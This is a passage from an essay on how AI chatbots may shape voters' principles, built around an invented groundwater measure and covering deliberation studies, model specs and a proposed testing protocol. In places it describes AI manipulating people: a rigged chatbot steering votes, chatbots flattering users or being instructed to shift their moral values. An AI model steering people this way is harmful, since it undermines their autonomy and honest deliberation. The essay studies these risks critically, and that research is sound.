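Under Noggle's own trickery account, from 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator thinks are faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. A campaigner who knows that the wells are safe, but describes the aunt carrying water home to make the resident worry more than she should, is using trickery. If the campaigner sincerely believed that the wells were at risk, the same description could be an honest appeal to the resident's sympathy.

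This is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear what a chatbot thinks the resident ought to believe or feel. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons. Klenk's account could cover a chatbot that developers trained to satisfy users, even if nobody meant to mislead them.

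An AI has to begin with some question, and any first question may influence the answer, but that doesn't entitle its designer to choose the order of questions that produces the most no votes. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* discusses a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as putting healthier food at eye level. The defence is that some influence is unavoidable. The encyclopedia compares this to the case of a man on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

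The chatbot in the second conversation did nothing like this, so an AI can supply a principle without manipulating anyone. Even then, the resident may not have good reason to think the principle is hers.

### Four marks of a principle that is one's own

A principle is more likely to be the resident's own if:

- it fits judgments she had already made;
- she would drop or revise it if it gave an answer she rejects;
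- another fair presentation of the issue would have led her to it;
- she can apply it without the AI.

None of these marks is sufficient, and a person can sometimes lack one and still have a principle of her own.

In the first conversation, the resident judged the three sales before anyone had stated a principle, so her judgments could be used to test whether the principle fit. The AI could ask about the same sales after the second conversation, but by then the stated principle might affect her answers.

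The resident's judgments also fit other principles, such as one that puts older wells before newer ones. That principle allows the distant orchard to buy water, protects her aunt unless she agrees to the sale, and gives the feed shop no claim. But it disagrees with the resident's sentence about a family that drilled a shallow well last year beside a much older farm. If the farm sells its right, her sentence gives the family a say, while the other principle doesn't protect them. An AI could have offered her either principle and truthfully told her that it fit everything she had said.

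More judgments would narrow the choice. Suppose there are 20 rival principles, and each has a 50% chance of matching any one of her judgments. On average, 2.5 of them would match three judgments by luck, but only about 0.3 would match six. Real principles give the same answer more often than this, so she would probably need to judge more cases, chosen because the principles give different answers to them.

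The principle doesn't have to fit all of the person's earlier judgments either. In reflective equilibrium, a person sometimes keeps her principle and gives up an earlier judgment, as the resident did when she stopped thinking the farmer was entitled to pump his neighbours' wells dry.

Suppose one well owner refuses every offer of compensation while an orchard dies for lack of water. The resident might decide that people in his position should have a say but not a veto. She would then be using her own judgment to revise the principle.

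But she might be even readier to revise a sentence she had accepted a minute earlier, because she isn't attached to it. If the AI raised an objection, she might drop the sentence, accept another, and drop that too when the AI questioned it. Someone who gives up every principle at the first difficulty hardly holds any of them. It is better evidence that the principle is hers if she can explain why the stubborn well owner is a problem for her sentence and why she changed that part of it.

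**Other fair presentations.** A fair presentation covers the main facts and objections in a way that people on both sides would accept. The resident could have heard about an elderly farmer who needs to sell his right in order to retire before she heard about the wells. If she would then have concluded that owners may sell as they please, her actual sentence depended partly on what she heard first.

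She could also reach the same principle from every presentation without having thought about it. Almost any discussion would lead her to agree that the county should treat everyone fairly, but she still wouldn't know how to vote. If everyone she knows distrusts newcomers, she might believe after every fair presentation that locals should get the water first, because it never occurs to her to question this.

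A fair process and an unfair one can also have the same result. *DeliberationBench* found that chatbots tended to move people's views in the same direction as deliberative polls had. But Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a chatbot could cause the same shift with faulty arguments or by giving only one side.

**Use without the AI.** A week later, a neighbour tells the resident about a farmer who wants to keep his water right but pump from a new, deeper well. Her sentence is about sales, and the farmer isn't selling anything. If she sees on her own that the people nearby should have a say for the same reason, she understands more than the sentence's wording.

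But people can skilfully apply principles they don't accept. A county clerk might apply the water code correctly to hundreds of disputes while believing it is unjust. Even someone who accepts a principle may have acquired it badly. Mele's Beth, for example, can use her new values to decide how to spend every hour of her week.

Beth lacks the first mark, because her new values conflict with the judgments she made before the brainwashing. So it helps to look for all four. But a chatbot that talked to the resident every evening for a year could slowly affect her judgments by choosing which sales she heard about, and she might end up with a principle that had all four marks. The marks are therefore better evidence about a single conversation than about a long relationship with an AI.

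The sentence in the second conversation might also have all four marks. If so, the AI guessed well and the resident lost little by accepting the sentence, but her agreement isn't enough to show that.

### If there was nothing to find

The hardest objection to this distinction comes from evidence that people construct many of their preferences while answering questions. The resident had never thought about feed shops until the AI mentioned one. The AI also chose the three sales, and other cases might have led her to state a different principle. Perhaps the AI supplied her principle in the first conversation too, only more slowly.

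The resident may have held general beliefs about ownership and harm for years, but these are compatible with many principles about groundwater. So even if people rarely start with nothing, her general beliefs don't show that she already had one of those principles in mind.

A better response is to accept that she constructed the principle and examine how she did it. In the first conversation, she made the judgments, noticed that she was treating her aunt and the shop owner differently, and found a reason for it. In the second, the AI did this work, and she only checked whether the result sounded right. Someone who works out 17 × 24 may not have known beforehand that the answer was 408, but she knows how she got it, can check it for mistakes, and can solve similar problems. Someone who copied the answer may be unable to do any of this.

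This response has a drawback. 17 × 24 equals 408 whichever method a person uses, but before the conversation there may have been no fact about which principle was the resident's. If there was none, the AI can only help her form a principle, well or badly, and can't discover it as a doctor discovers an illness. The word "surfacing" is therefore partly a figure of speech.

It also means giving up the idea that she has only one answer. Another good conversation might have led her to the opposite principle, and that would have been hers too. The mark about other fair presentations would then have to be weaker, requiring only that she still accept her principle after hearing another one, even if she wouldn't have arrived at it through that presentation.

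Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as forming a principle well. Comparing cases suits people who think moral views should be consistent and open to argument, but a person who thinks she should follow her church's teaching on land use might regard the exercise as a mistake.

These are real losses, but it is harder to accept that every constructed preference is equally good. If that were true, it wouldn't matter whether the resident formed hers after a fair hearing or after talking to a chatbot that one side had paid for.

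### When it is reasonable to rely on others

The resident can reasonably take a hydrologist's word on how far the wells will drop. It is more controversial whether she can take a moral principle on trust in the same way.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. Understanding would involve being able to explain the reasons in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because people should do the right thing for the right reasons. The resident who accepted the AI's sentence may be in Eleanor's position, and one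 way to find out would be to see whether the resident can apply the sentence without the AI.

Hills's critics reply that moral deference is often sensible. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people rightly ask others for moral advice, for example when they suspect that they are biased. The resident might worry that she is thinking too much about her aunt. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that when a decision could wrong other people, someone who insists on deciding for herself exposes them to extra risk if an adviser is more likely to be right.

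Enoch's argument has some force here, since the vote affects everyone who depends on the aquifer. Still, the resident would need reason to think the AI is more reliable than she is about what owners and neighbours owe each other. She can check a hydrologist's forecasts against later water levels, but no similar record exists for moral advice. Even if she has good reason to defer, she may still lack the understanding that Hills describes, and deferring would not by itself make the principle her own.

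Voters can also defer without borrowing a principle. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated measures to reform insurance, and Lupia (1994) surveyed some of these voters for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*. Those who knew little about the measures' contents but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters, while poorly informed voters without this cue voted differently.

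The blogger jbroad, who reanalysed Lupia's original data 25 years later, argues that the survey asked about the wrong kind of knowledge for judging whether a vote was informed. The scoring also gave people higher knowledge scores for leaving questions unanswered, although a blank may only mean that a person was unsure. The study's comparison of the two groups is therefore less exact than it seems, but its explanation of how a cue can help remains plausible.

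A voter who wanted cheaper insurance could use the industry's support for a measure as a cue to predict how it would probably affect her premiums. She already knew which effect she wanted. In a statement on Newswise (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins write that a reasoned choice doesn't require full information but does require "the ability to predict the consequences of actions".

The resident could use a cue in the same way. If she wants to protect shallow wells, and a well owners' association she trusts opposes the measure, she has a good reason to vote no even if she never reads the measure. In the second conversation, by contrast, the AI suggested what she should want the measure to achieve. She can't learn how much she should care about owners or wells by finding out who supports a measure.

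Deference is a reasoned choice when a person knows she is deferring, has evidence beyond the adviser's own word that the adviser is reliable, and knows enough about the adviser's interests to allow for them. She might follow a neighbour on the water board because she has agreed with him for ten years and has no time to study this measure. She could also trust his moral judgment, as long as she doesn't later mistake it for her own. Relying on an AI is much harder to defend when she doesn't know who chose its instructions, or when she believes she worked out a principle that she only accepted.

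### What researchers and developers want AI to do

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI can help large numbers of people deliberate without replacing their reasoning. It would summarise, translate, moderate and ask questions, while people reached the conclusions themselves. They distinguish an AI that discovers agreement among views people have already expressed from one that generates a statement for people to agree on, and they think the second risks replacing deliberation. The same distinction applies to one person if she has already made some judgments. If she has made hardly any, like the resident at the start, the AI has little to discover.

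One of the methods they favour supplies nothing. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, an AI asked people to give arguments for their own positions and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. Feeling in control is weak evidence that they did their own reasoning, since most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that biased suggestions had influenced them. An AI that adds no information also can't tell the resident about the wells.

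Among other safeguards, Enríquez and colleagues want people to validate what an AI generates, and want the AI to offer several options instead of one recommendation. Validation alone would allow the second conversation, because the resident approved the sentence. Offering several options would help more, because she would have to compare them.

Chatbot companies have published rules on similar questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced rules revised around five values. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's earlier *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

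Under OpenAI's new rules, the model should also consider how a person might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person might decide as a decision already made. So if ChatGPT predicted that the resident would want to protect the wells, it could tell her about them, but it shouldn't advise her as though she had already chosen to protect them.

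Models may still use what they remember about a person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user comparing job offers who once said she wanted predictable hours. The model may consider this if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. This is much better than using the assumption silently, but choice blindness experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a false account of their views.

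Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows people to rely on Claude in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic compares healthy reliance on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and adds that people's trust should depend on how reliable the AI is. On political questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions to itself. One reason is that a model that nudged everyone it talked to towards its own views could make people's opinions more alike.

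Anthropic also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This is close to Christman's test and has the same limits. It would catch the rigged chatbot if the model recognised that it was steering people. It would probably miss an AI that accidentally steered the resident through its choice of questions, or one that openly gave her a principle she was happy to accept.

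These rules describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. These passages also don't clearly forbid the second conversation, in which the AI honestly suggested a principle and left the resident free to reject it.

The AI could do better by offering two principles: people whose wells could run dry should have a say, and older wells should take priority over newer ones. It could then ask about the family that drilled a well last year. If the resident chose the first principle because she thought the family should have a say too, the words would still be the AI's, but she would have her own reason for choosing them.

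## Which tests show whose reasoning produced a view?

Suppose the county wanted to offer residents a chatbot that helps them find their own reasons. Asking users whether it had worked wouldn't be enough, because people often claim views as their own when someone else has shaped them. The county could instead change something that shouldn't matter much to a person who has thought the issue through, such as which summary she reads first, and see whether her view changes. It could also take the AI away and see what she can still do. Neither test observes her reasoning directly, and each detects only one way in which a view can depend on the AI and may miss others.

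Two large studies have looked for AI influence without such tests. One compared chatbots with deliberative polls, and the other searched real conversations for signs that people were handing over their judgment.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots move people's views in the same directions as deliberation does. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. The 4,088 American participants gave their views on one set of proposals, talked to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and gave their views again.

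About three quarters of the participants discussed their proposals with the chatbot. The rest, a control group, chatted with it about travel. Their answers show how much responses change when people just talk to an AI and see the same questions twice. The researchers used six models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They didn't ask the models to persuade anyone. In the policy discussions, they gave each model only one standing instruction, to keep its name and maker secret.

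Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the polls. This held for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had about the same influence, although participants liked some of them considerably more than others.

On a scale of 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The difference between this rise and the travel group's change could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican barely changed after the conversations, but it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, though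 the researchers didn't test this.

An invented example shows how a matching average can hide such differences. Four residents rate the groundwater measure from 0 to 10.

| | Before | After a weekend of discussion | After talking to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The average rises by one point in both cases. But the weekend brought Ana's and Dev's views closer together, while the chatbot left Ana's view unchanged and made the measure's supporters favour it more strongly. Even if every resident had moved by the same amount both times, their reasons for moving could have differed between the two. Ben might have become more favourable at the weekend because an expert explained how buyers could pay for deeper wells, and after the chatbot because it praised his open mind.

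Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching shifts can come from different processes, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They add that a chatbot could sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by giving people information that moves them the other way, but would then score worse on the benchmark.

The comparison is more useful for detecting when a model pushes many people in a direction that informed discussion doesn't. A mismatch would be especially suspicious if it benefited the company that made the model. But the comparison needs a recent deliberative poll on the same question. The researchers left out immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll, and the county has no poll on groundwater.

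### Looking for handed-over judgment in real conversations

In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, wanted to know how often an AI distorts people's beliefs, actions or value judgments. They count a value judgment as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's values. In one of their examples, which is close to the groundwater question, someone who believes a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. A conversation with an AI presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first.

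A conversation rarely shows what a person valued before it began, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which they define by whether the user leaves moral judgments to the AI. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for distorted value judgments | What happens in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values | Nearly all |
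| Mild | She sometimes asks what it thinks is right, but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgment to it | About 1 in 2,100 |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,000 or so. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, including other kinds of distortion and risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

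That is reasonable agreement for such a subjective task, but the severe rate is still uncertain. One in 2,100 amounts to roughly 700 conversations. If Opus had wrongly labelled as severe 1 in 300 of the conversations it rated, about half of those 700 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error that rare. The first model also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture rather than a precise count.

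They also looked for distortion that had actually happened, using signs such as a user's regret. They found no cases involving value judgments, but they don't conclude that there were none. A user who regrets taking the AI's moral advice may never return to say so, and a user who has adopted its values without noticing wouldn't express regret. The researchers also had no confirmed case to test this part of the software on.

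Users' approval was not a reliable test either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

A transcript also doesn't show what a person does with the AI's answer. If the chatbot gave the resident a principle and she agreed once, her conversation would probably rate as mild at most. A neighbour who asked for its moral opinion thirty times out of curiosity, and privately rejected every answer, could rate as severe. The study is good evidence that people sometimes ask an AI to do their moral reasoning, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether people adopt that reasoning as their own.

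### Two accurate summaries with opposite emphases

In an opposite-summary test, the county would write two summaries of the groundwater measure and have people on both sides check that each is accurate. One stresses that the water could save orchards and that selling would let elderly owners retire. The other stresses that shallow wells would drop by three metres and that many households can't afford to deepen them. A computer randomly assigns each resident one summary to read, and she says whether she supports the measure. Everyone then reads both summaries, along with answers to common questions, and votes again. All groundwater results from here on are invented.

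| | Read about owners first | Read about wells first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support after one summary | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Support after reading everything | 54% | 52% | 2 points |

Since the summaries were randomly assigned, they are the likely cause of the 18-point gap. At least 18% of residents would have given a different answer if they had read the other summary. The test measures how much a group's views depend on emphasis, but it can't establish whether a particular resident's answer would have changed, because nobody can read both summaries first.

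The county would need a fairly large sample. If about half of each group supports the measure and each group has n people, the gap between the groups has a standard error of √(0.5/n). Researchers usually treat a gap as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors wide, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wider, or 2.8 in all. For a gap of 10 percentage points:

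2.8 × √(0.5/n) = 0.10, so n ≈ 390

With 390 people in each group, the county could reliably detect a gap of 10 points. With 100 in each, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, and might well miss the one in the table.

The gap could have fallen from 18 points to 2 even if residents didn't think the matter through. With 390 people per group, the final gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true gap might still be 9. Reducing the margin to 3.5 points would take four times as many people. The extra reading might also have confused residents so much that they guessed, which would put both groups near 50%. Or the extra material might have favoured one side and persuaded everyone to support it.

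A gap that remains doesn't prove the opposite, because reflection can lead careful people to different conclusions depending on where they start. The gap should still worry the county, since it would mean that whoever chose the first summary had influenced the result.

If the county asks only for a yes or no, it may also miss changes in people's reasons. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens when AI systems repeatedly pass on a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Readers of the final version found it much less balanced than the original (4.5 compared with 6.5 on a seven-point scale) and gave more weight to safety, but their support for hosting the speaker was about the same.

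It could therefore also ask residents to rate considerations such as owners' freedom and the risk to wells. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the Deliberative Reason Index, which can score the answers. People rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few policies. For every pair of people, the index compares how far they agree on the statements with how far they agree on the policies. The score is high when people who share reasons also share conclusions. But a chatbot could produce a high score by giving people one of two ready-made sets of reasons, each with a matching conclusion.

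Xu and colleagues ran the first half of an opposite-summary test by giving people summaries of either the benefits or the harms of things such as raw milk. Each group had about 400 people, close to the number the county would need. They didn't then show everyone both summaries, and a limited search found no study of AI summaries that did.

### A statement the person never supported

In a planted-statement test, the AI interviews each resident and writes a statement of the principle it infers from her answers. It then shows her that statement and a planted one that conflicts with what she said, in random order, and asks whether each expresses her view. For example, 85% of residents might endorse the real statement and 60% the planted one.

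Reporting only the 85% would make a company's interviewer look very good, but most people also accepted a principle that their own interview didn't support. One way to estimate how many residents recognized the principle their interview supported is to assume that some can always tell the two statements apart and the rest agree equally often with either. Under that assumption, 25% can tell them apart, and the other 75% agree with either one 80% of the time.

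If real and planted statements are equally common, a statement has only a 59% chance of being real when a resident says yes to it, and a 73% chance of being planted when she says no.

The result depends heavily on the planted statement. If it is absurd, everyone will reject it and the interviewer will look better than it is. If it is too mild, people may sincerely agree with it as well as with their own view. The resident believes that owners should be free to sell and that neighbours deserve a say, so she might reasonably endorse a sentence supporting either. A good planted statement would conflict with her judgment of a case she has already considered.

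The closest real example concerns values in general, not a policy. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks. The AI then answered five questions, such as what the wealthy owe society, as each person might. Participants rated how much each of four unlabelled answers sounded like them. On a scale where 100% means "very much like me", answers based on their conversations averaged 77%, answers from a random persona 51%, and answers written to sound like their opposite 35%.

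So these participants could usually recognise themselves, but bland answers that had nothing to do with them still got half marks, partly because they were agreeable and could suit almost anyone. One participant rated both his own answer and his opposite's highly because he agreed with something in each. The ratings also didn't separate an answer's content from its style. The researchers recruited all 20 participants, who were young adults, through their own networks, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people.

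Planting statements also raises an ethical problem. People in the choice blindness experiments moved towards views they had never expressed, and some of the change remained a week later. The county could reduce this risk by warning residents beforehand that some statements may be wrong and telling them before they leave which one was planted. But the warning would make them more alert than in ordinary use, so the test would measure whether they can spot a mistake rather than whether they usually do.

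### What the person can do without the AI

The next three tests start after the conversation ends, preferably the next day, when the resident can no longer see what the AI wrote.

In a transfer test, she decides new cases. Suppose she has written that people whose wells could run dry should have a say in a sale. The nearest rival principle is that older wells take priority over newer ones. The county gives her eight cases in which the two principles lead to different decisions. In one, a quarry buys a right that would lower the water in the wells of a housing estate built last year. In another, the buyer is a vineyard whose well is older than its neighbours'. The county then compares her decisions with those her principle implies. Someone who guessed would match the principle in at least seven of the eight cases only 3.5% of the time.

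A high score shows that the resident can apply her principle to cases the AI never mentioned, but not that she worked it out herself, since a bright person could do the same with a principle she had only read. The county should therefore give the same cases to residents who have only read the principle. It could also ask some residents about similar cases before the conversation, to see whether the principle fits judgments they already held or whether the conversation changed those judgments.

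A limited search found no transfer test on policy views formed with an AI's help, but there are two related studies. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma without AI after their conversation with a chatbot, and the earlier shift in their values had almost disappeared. How favourably people rated the chatbot did not predict how much their values had shifted. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) studied fact-checking in India, Singapore and the United States, and found no lasting improvement a week after people had received help in telling true claims from false ones. An apparent lasting effect in the United States came from showing people the same items twice, which is a good reason to use new cases.

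In an explanation test, the resident tells a neighbour who has never heard of the measure why she plans to vote no. Raters who don't know which conversation she had then check whether she connects a fact, such as the drop in the wells, to her principle and her vote. This would identify someone who remembers only a conclusion.

The content of an explanation is more informative than its fluency, which should count for little. When Wu had people explain choices they hadn't made, their explanations were as long as those for their real choices and took no longer to write. But some who hadn't reported the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Repeating the AI's phrases shows where the resident got the words but not whether she understands them. The raters would learn more from her answer to a follow-up question that the AI never raised, such as whether renters should also have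 a say.

The BallotBot and AI-Voyager studies came close to this test, since people in both gave reasons or explanations without the AI. Neither study was designed to establish whether the reasons were the person's own or the AI's.

The last task is to state the best objection to her own view. To judge the answers fairly, the county could mix residents' objections with ones written by people who hold the opposing view, then ask these opponents which objections express their view well. If they approved of 80% of the opponents' objections and 60% of the residents', the residents would be doing three quarters as well as the opponents.

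Asking a person to put her opponent's case shows whether she knows the objections to her view. It would probably catch someone who had read only the summary about wells and never considered an owner's retirement. But she may have got the objection from the AI along with her principle, and people can recite an objection without weighing it. It helps to ask her what would have to be true for the objection to change her mind. The test also favours articulate people, and someone who puts an opponent's case badly may still have good reasons of her own. A limited search found no study that had used the test on policy views formed with an AI's help.

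### Asking again weeks later

A retest repeats the question after the conversation's influence has had time to fade. Researchers have retested political opinions that an AI tried to change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to GPT-4o about political issues, and 36% to 42% of its effect on their opinions remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later.

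Views that an AI has talked someone into therefore tend to fade, but they don't always disappear. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments still had an effect after two weeks, although only about 50 people took part. So giving the same answer a month later doesn't show that the resident reached it by her own reasoning. Giving a different answer doesn't show that she lacked reasons either, since most of the policy shift produced by a whole weekend of discussion in America in One Room also faded.

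The retest is more informative if the county adds a comparison group and asks people for their reasons. Suppose 80% of the residents the AI interviewed repeat their answer after a month, compared with 72% of those who only read the official guide. The county could then attribute only about 8 percentage points of that stability to the interview. If those who repeat their answer can also explain why, and can apply the reason to a new case, they are doing more than remembering that they said yes or no.

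Some people won't return for the follow-up. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 84% of participants returned after a week. That is a good rate, but if people who felt manipulated were less likely to return, the county's results would look too favourable.

### A protocol for the county

The county can run all these tests on the same people. For each resident, a computer randomly chooses which summary she reads first and, independently, whether the AI interviews her without proposing a principle or gives her one. Because the choices are independent, 780 people are enough for both comparisons, each of which splits them into two groups of 390. The second choice lets the county compare residents who worked towards a principle with residents who received one.

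| Session | What each resident does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Gives her view and judges a few cases. Reads one summary and votes. Talks to the AI and writes down or accepts a principle. If the AI interviewed her, checks a real and a planted statement and then learns which was which. | 45 minutes |
| Next day, without AI | Explains her view and judges eight new cases. Reads everything, votes again and states the best objection to her view. | 20 minutes |
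| Four weeks later, without AI | Votes again, gives her reasons and judges new cases. | 15 minutes |

If 90% of residents return the next day and 84% of those return after four weeks, the county would have to recruit about 1,030 to finish with 780. Paying residents $20 an hour would cost about $25,500. Paying two raters $30 an hour to each spend two minutes on every explanation and objection would add about $3,700. The total of roughly $29,000 leaves out the work of writing fair summaries and choosing cases. That work may be the hardest part, because opponents have to agree that the materials are fair.

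The tests also make the study less realistic, because residents who judge cases, explain themselves and look for objections are doing much of the thinking that the tests are meant to detect. They may end up with better reasons than people who use the same chatbot at home for five minutes before voting. The county could estimate this effect by letting some residents skip everything between the conversation and the final session.

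The county should decide in advance what would count as failure. If residents the AI interviewed did no better on the new cases and explanations than residents it had given a principle, the county would have no evidence that the interview had helped them reason, even if they all said it had. If they did better but the gap between the two summaries stayed at 18 points, the interview would have helped people build reasons on whatever they read first. The county would then need to fix the summaries before offering anyone the chatbot.

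## When can an AI speak for someone who has not formed a view?

Most residents won't take part in a study like this, and some won't have time to look into the measure. The county could offer each of them an AI representative. Suppose the groundwater resident works nights and can't attend the public meeting on sales. An AI could predict her vote, argue for her at the meeting, or summarize her opinion and everyone else's in a single text.

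An AI that speaks for a county resident can fail in different ways depending on the task. Its prediction of her view may not match what she would say. If it argues for her, it may have to respond to an offer she has never heard of. A summary of a thousand opinions may describe the county fairly but leave hers out. And if she has no settled view, the AI must either report that or invent one for her.

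### Predicting a vote

The county would need a digital twin of her to predict her vote. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well such twins predict policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, such as investing in renewable energy or strengthening a scheme for subsidised pharmacies. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then had the models predict the choices of the other half.

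The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing voters prefer the other candidate's. They also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't apply. These were small or old models, first tested in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

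But the models had only a short description of each person, including details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two women with the same description would get the same predicted votes, even if one had an aunt whose well had run dry. If yes-or-no votes are as easy to predict as these choices, an accuracy of 77% would mean about three wrong votes per person on a ballot with 14 measures, like Colorado's, and 70% would mean about four. More data about each person would remove some of the errors, but not those caused by people changing their answers.

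All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without one. If twins cast real votes, some groups would therefore be represented less accurately than others.

The twins were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were. When Gudiño-Rosero added a model's predictions for some of the others, the share rose to about 75%. A county could reasonably use twins to supplement a small survey, but it would still be estimating people's first answers, including any they made up on the spot.

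### Delegates and trustees

An AI twin that predicts votes is what political theorists call a delegate, a representative who does what people currently want. A trustee instead uses their own judgment about what is best for the people they represent. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would be betraying them.

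Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in AI. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then had four models vote for each of them. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave each outcome a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and software combined the scores:

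U = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + δ³u₄ + δ⁴u₅ + δ⁵u₆

Here u₁ is the score for the first five years, u₂ the score for the next five, and so on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for whichever outcome has the higher total.

Suppose a trustee expects the groundwater measure to help the resident's town at first but hurt it as the wells drop. The scores below are invented.

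| Outcome | Scores for the six periods | Total if δ = 1 | Total if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure passes | 80, 60, 40, 30, 30, 30 | 270 | 127 |
| Measure fails | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 300 | 98 |

The trustee votes no if all periods count equally, and yes if each period counts half as much as the one before. The resident has not chosen the discount factor δ or the scores. Much of what she would have to decide for herself is how much weight to give the next generation's wells.

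When Fulay and colleagues gave more weight to the long term, the trustees moved towards positions on which experts largely agree. Averaged over the four models, support for restricting carbon emissions was about 75% with delegates and almost 100% with trustees. But the trustees' answers also shifted on questions without an expert consensus. Support for increasing immigration rose from about 59% to 92%, closer to the models' position when they were not asked to represent a voter. Much of the shift came from Republican and low-income profiles.

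The models' own positions agreed with the experts on every consensus issue, so the experiment can't show whether trustees were following the evidence or their own defaults. The voters were also imaginary, so no real voter could say whether a trustee had served them well.

Neither the delegate role nor the trustee role suits an AI speaking for someone without a settled view. A delegate has no present wish to follow, so it falls back on what similar people say. A trustee can produce a confident answer whether or not the person has a view, and on a contested question that answer may mostly reflect the model. Somebody also has to decide what the person's long-term interests are, which is a difficulty that full-information accounts of preference share.

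### Dutch tests of voting advice

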